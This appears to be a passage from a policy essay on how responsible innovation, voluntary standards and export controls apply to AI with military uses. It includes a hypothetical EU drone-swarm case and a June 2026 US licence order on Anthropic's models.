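The main objection to leaving this to developers is that care takes time and rivals may not wait. Everybody benefits if AI is safe, but a company that delays a product to test it bears the disadvantage alone. Boulanin and colleagues accept this and call responsible innovation a collective-action problem. They cite reports that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT led Google and Anthropic to release their own products sooner, and that many safety staff later left OpenAI because they thought it was taking too little care.

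A company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment when politics changes. In January 2025 the new US administration revoked an executive order that had encouraged companies to work with the government to prevent misuse. At a summit in Paris the next month, the vice president criticised some of the companies' safeguards as partisan and harmful to innovation. Around the same time, Meta and YouTube relaxed some of their restrictions. These examples mostly concern the moderation of posts and videos, so they are only indirect evidence about how companies test AI models for weapons risks.

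Governments have also changed their minds about what counts as misuse. Ukraine's armed forces have relied heavily on modified commercial technology, and several European countries now worry less about civilian products ending up in weapons. Germany began to reconsider the "civil clauses" that keep some of its universities out of military research. A developer who wants to prevent harmful military use therefore has to decide whose military use is harmful, and the method offers no way to make that decision.

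The problem for small companies is money. Large American developers can hire biologists and chemists to test their models. The small firms SIPRI consulted had little or no staff for dual-use risks and seldom treated them as a top priority. They asked for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways of screening customers. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that small firms use free online guidance and outside help, that industry bodies write material for them, and that governments provide testing facilities they can share. This seems realistic for a firm with one specialised product, but a checklist won't be enough for a small firm that adapts a powerful general-purpose model.

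Universities promote researchers for publishing, so a junior scientist who spends months on a risk assessment gets little credit for it. SIPRI proposes making responsible practice a criterion for promotion and offering awards for it. Righetti and Boulanin add that funding agencies could require a risk assessment, and that journals could treat a serious one as a publishable contribution. They consider awards the easiest place to start because mandatory assessments would need a consensus that may be hard to reach. Awards are also the weakest of these measures, since researchers can ignore them without penalty.

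### Minimum standards

These pressures are why Boulanin and colleagues want states to set common minimum standards, so that careful companies do not lose out to careless ones. They point to two early steps, the Group of Seven's 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI and the EU's AI Act. The Group of Seven code has 11 recommendations, including testing throughout a system's life and reporting incidents, but it is voluntary. The AI Act includes requirements for general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply. That code is also voluntary, after heavy lobbying and partly, it seems, because evaluation methods were still immature. Both codes leave companies to work out which risks to test for first and how.

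At SIPRI's meetings in spring 2025, large AI companies favoured light national regulation and doubted that a UN body could react quickly enough. Academics and civil society groups more often wanted binding rules with enforcement. Participants from countries with little AI industry were more supportive of international governance, which many saw as the only way to correct harms that fall mainly on poorer countries.

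Boulanin and colleagues are firmer about the need for standards than about what they should require. They recommend that governments support education in responsible AI, build capacity for independent testing, and give resources to companies, especially small ones. Governments can begin all three without a new international agreement, which is an advantage when the major powers are barely cooperating. But none of these measures obliges companies to do anything, and a company that skipped its evaluations to launch first would face no penalty.

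## Applying both approaches to AI

The control lists have no general entry for AI, so an exporter has to work out whether a particular algorithm, data set or model is tied closely enough to a listed item to be controlled. Brockmann's 2026 SIPRI backgrounder explains how to do this and where the method stops working.

### Algorithms, training data and models

Software needs a licence if the list names it, or if someone "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance or functions that put it on the list. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which contains the EU list, limits this to the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible"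 for that performance or those functions. AI can count as software or as technology. Wassenaar's examples of technical data include models, formulae and tables, and Brockmann thinks they could conceivably cover algorithms, training data and finished AI models.

Suppose a firm is building a missile that recognises its target in infrared images, and it starts with a standard image-recognition algorithm that anyone can download. By Brockmann's reasoning, the algorithm would usually fail the "required" test because it has so many other uses, such as recognising birds in photographs, even if the finished targeting model passed.

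Training data are harder to judge. It is difficult to tell what a large collection of unlabelled pictures is for, but ten thousand infrared images of tanks, labelled by vehicle type, fairly clearly have a specific purpose. The trained model is usually easiest to judge, since its weights (the numerical settings it acquires in training) reflect how the data were selected and labelled. Brockmann adds that many arms producers label their own data or commission a proprietary dataset, which makes it easier to tell whether the data or the resulting software was made for a weapon.

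Both tests depend on a link to a listed item, so they work badly for products with many uses. An army can put an off-the-shelf model into a sensitive system even if a company built it for general use. Brockmann accepts this gap because controlling every widely applicable model and data set would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. But the most capable general-purpose models are therefore among the least likely to meet the tests, however much they could help an attacker.

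A list can name an algorithm directly when its function is narrow. The EU list covers real-time algorithms that predict and prevent component failures in certain aircraft flight control systems, but not algorithms for off-line maintenance. Brockmann suggests new entries for specific sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, with parameters that would make the related data and models easier to classify. Wassenaar members would still have to agree on these entries, or the EU would have to act outside Wassenaar again.

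Catch-all controls fill part of the gap because they can apply to unlisted AI meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. There is much less guidance for other military uses. After years of debate, states have no common rule on which uses in conventional weapons are too dangerous to supply AI for. Brockmann wants governments to say which uses should trigger controls, with fully autonomous weapons as a possible example. He also wants them to publish how they interpret "required" and "specially designed or modified", because some read the terms more strictly than others.

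Enforcement is difficult even when the classification is clear. Nearly all transfers of AI are intangible, so proving a violation may require an audit with digital forensics. Some researchers also do not realise that they are exporters. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* raises a further question that governments have largely left unaddressed: how the rules apply to the text or code that a model generates for a user.

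### Published work and basic research

Researchers share much of their AI work openly, and export control lists exempt a good deal of it. The exemptions for technology differ from those for software, for example in the EU list's general notes on non-nuclear items.

| Exemption | Technology, such as a paper or design | Software, such as code |
|---|---|---|
| Already "in the public domain" | Yes | Yes |
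| Basic scientific research | Yes | No |
| Minimum information for a patent application | Yes | No |
| On general retail sale, for users to install themselves | No | Yes, except information-security software |

The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) names the December 2024 Wassenaar list as one of the sources for this version. Wassenaar's members have since agreed a newer list, dated December 2025 (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Control Lists*). The changes announced since then concern particular items, and Brockmann's 2026 account still includes the exemptions for public information and basic research.

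Basic scientific research means work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. A proof about how large groups of moving objects stay in formation would probably qualify for this exemption, but a method for getting drones to search a forest probably would not. The exemption could not cover the method's code in any case.

The EU list defines "in the public domain" as technology or software that "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright does not count as a restriction. This clearly covers a paper that is already online, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers uploading one. On a strict reading, the author needs a licence before uploading controlled work, because the work is not yet public. On a lenient reading, anyone could avoid the controls by posting a file.

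The definition can also work against responsible innovation. A laboratory restricts dissemination if it gives its code only to people who identify themselves and forbids them to pass it on. If the code is on the list, that laboratory cannot use the exemption, but a less careful one that has already released similar code to everyone can. The lenient reading would give the less careful laboratory this advantage from the start.

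### A drone-swarm algorithm

A hypothetical university group in the EU has written an algorithm that lets twenty drones divide up a search area and avoid one another without a pilot for each. The group wants to put the code and a paper in an open repository. The steps below are also illustrative, but the list entries are real.

The EU list controls drones that can fly out of the operator's sight and stay up for at least an hour. It also controls those that can stay up for 30 minutes to an hour if they can take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 kilometres per hour. The list includes software specially designed or modified to operate any of these drones. The aerospace category has no separate entry for swarms.

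| Step | Is a licence needed? | What a responsible-innovation review would add | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group designs the algorithm and tests it in simulation | No, since nothing leaves the EU | It asks who else might want such a swarm, while the design can still change | The group or its university |
| It flies the swarm on small drones with 20 minutes' endurance | No, and these drones fall below the thresholds | It considers how much easier flight-tested code is to misuse | The group or its university |
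| It adapts the code to a drone with two hours' endurance and sends it to a partner outside the EU | Probably, because the group has modified the software for a listed drone | It checks who the partner works with and whether the partner needs this version | The licensing authority, as well as the university |
| It uploads the code and paper | Probably not for the general version, possibly for the adapted one | It may advise leaving out the adapted code or releasing the work in stages | The group, the university or the repository; the authority only if a licence is needed |
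| Other people copy the files | Not for unrestricted copies | It watches for misuse and warns others | Nobody can recall the copies |

Whether the paper needs a licence is harder to decide than the table suggests, and two competent licensing officers could well disagree. A swarm algorithm does not keep a drone in the air longer or help it cope with wind, so it is hard to call the algorithm "peculiarly responsible" for those features. But it might help drones fly out of the operator's sight, which is also part of the definition. The EU list also covers technology required to develop controlled software, so a detailed paper on the adapted code could need a licence even if a general one did not.

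The thresholds also change with the market. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* eased controls on civil drones with less than an hour's endurance, because such drones were widely available from foreign suppliers. The change covered exports to most Wassenaar members.

If the general version needs no licence, the authority has little power over the upload, because an open repository has no named customer whose plans could trigger a catch-all control. Only people closer to the work can then prevent publication, and they may have no duty to ask for a review. A review can also miss important risks. Boulanin and colleagues warn that responsible innovation is not a "cure-all", since people who look at one set of risks will not automatically find others. A board that discussed only collisions and privacy might approve the swarm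 without considering its military use.

If a review goes well, it can catch the general version, which export controls would probably let through. The licence requirement matters more for the adapted version, because the authority can refuse a licence even when the researchers see no problem. Brockmann treats the two approaches as complementary in this way, and lists responsible innovation alongside export controls, responsible procurement, research security and sanctions as ways to prevent misuse.

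### Building responsible innovation into the regimes

In *Reforming Export Control Regimes*, an article in *Global Policy*, Stella Blumfelde (2026) goes further and proposes making responsible innovation part of how the regimes work. Blumfelde, a research fellow at the University of Bologna, argues that the regimes were built for physical goods and slower innovation. She also argues that debates about reform have focused on the regimes' design and membership and neglected the processes that determine how well they perform.

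She turns three capacities from responsible innovation into practices. Anticipation becomes forward-looking risk assessment, institutional learning becomes regular review, and structured participation becomes organised engagement with non-state actors such as companies and universities. She wants to add these to the existing regimes rather than create a new system. In the drone case, for example, Wassenaar's experts might ask roboticists which swarm abilities will matter in five years and set a date to check whether the answer has changed.

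Blumfelde's diagnosis resembles Brockmann's, but that alone does not show that she draws on his work, and her article's abstract mentions neither him nor SIPRI. His 2019 SIPRI report was also about process, but its track 1.5 meetings were occasional, whereas Blumfelde wants engagement to be a regular part of the system.

Her proposal differs from voluntary practice mainly in who makes the assessment and whom the result binds. A laboratory that reviews its own swarm project can change the code the same week, but its decision does not bind other laboratories. Governments that assess swarming together could turn their conclusion into a licence requirement for every exporter in the member states, including those who never think about misuse. That would reduce the advantage of careless competitors, but it would take much longer than a laboratory's own review and would not help with projects outside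 the control lists.

The consensus rule is the biggest obstacle. A permanent risk-assessment process would need every member's approval, as would any resulting list change. A state already vetoing new items has little reason to accept a procedure for finding more. Regular reviews could at least force members to discuss a subject on a fixed date, but any member could still block a change.

Even so, an assessment can be useful when a regime cannot act on it, because states and the EU have been adopting blocked Wassenaar proposals on their own. Better risk assessment in Wassenaar could improve the controls they adopt. It would help less with Blumfelde's aim of preserving the regimes' multilateral foundations, since smaller groups would still make the decisions.

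Confidentiality seems easier to manage. According to the online course text *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual use export controls*, regime meetings bring together licensing officials, technical experts, and enforcement and intelligence officers. Participants would probably say much less with a drone manufacturer in the room. Members could instead hold separate sessions in which outsiders explain a technology without learning which licences governments have refused or what their intelligence services know. However, the outsiders could not tell whether anyone had used their advice. Companies may also argue for thresholds high enough to leave their own products uncontrolled, so the sessions would need academics and other critics as well.

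Some exchange with industry already takes place within these limits. In 2025 the Wassenaar Arrangement updated its public guidelines on internal compliance programmes, which describe good practice for companies without disclosing any member's secrets. This falls well short of structured participation, because the guidance goes only from governments to industry.

### Unilateral control in June 2026

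A government can act alone without waiting for a regime. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company. The order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

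Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, write that the order was the first US export control on an AI model itself rather than on the chips used to train it. The Biden administration had proposed controls on model weights in January 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser attribute the order to a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. The government was therefore using an export control because it doubted a developer's own precautions. Outsiders could not easily check that reasoning because the government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes.

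The letter named one company's products, so it did not have to define dangerous AI by technical parameters. It also took effect at once, whereas a regime often needs years to change a list. But Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June. In a statement published in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic planned to restore global access to Fable 5 the next day.

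In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) see the episode as part of a wider instability. Export controls now cost American technology companies so much that governments tighten them and then relent. Bloomfield and Gordon propose pairing strict controls with tax credits for the affected industries. That might make American controls last longer, but it would not get other countries to join them.

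The United States did not need its allies' consent to cut off their citizens, and neither Graylin and Rosenwasser nor Bloomfield and Gordon mention any consultation. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order damaged trust in American AI. They point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day, and that the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". The timing is weak evidence that the order caused these releases, because training such a model takes much longer than a day, but the order did give both companies a sales argument. The US government can close an American service within hours by sending a letter, but it cannot withdraw a model that people elsewhere have already downloaded, or make Japan or the EU restrict their own developers.
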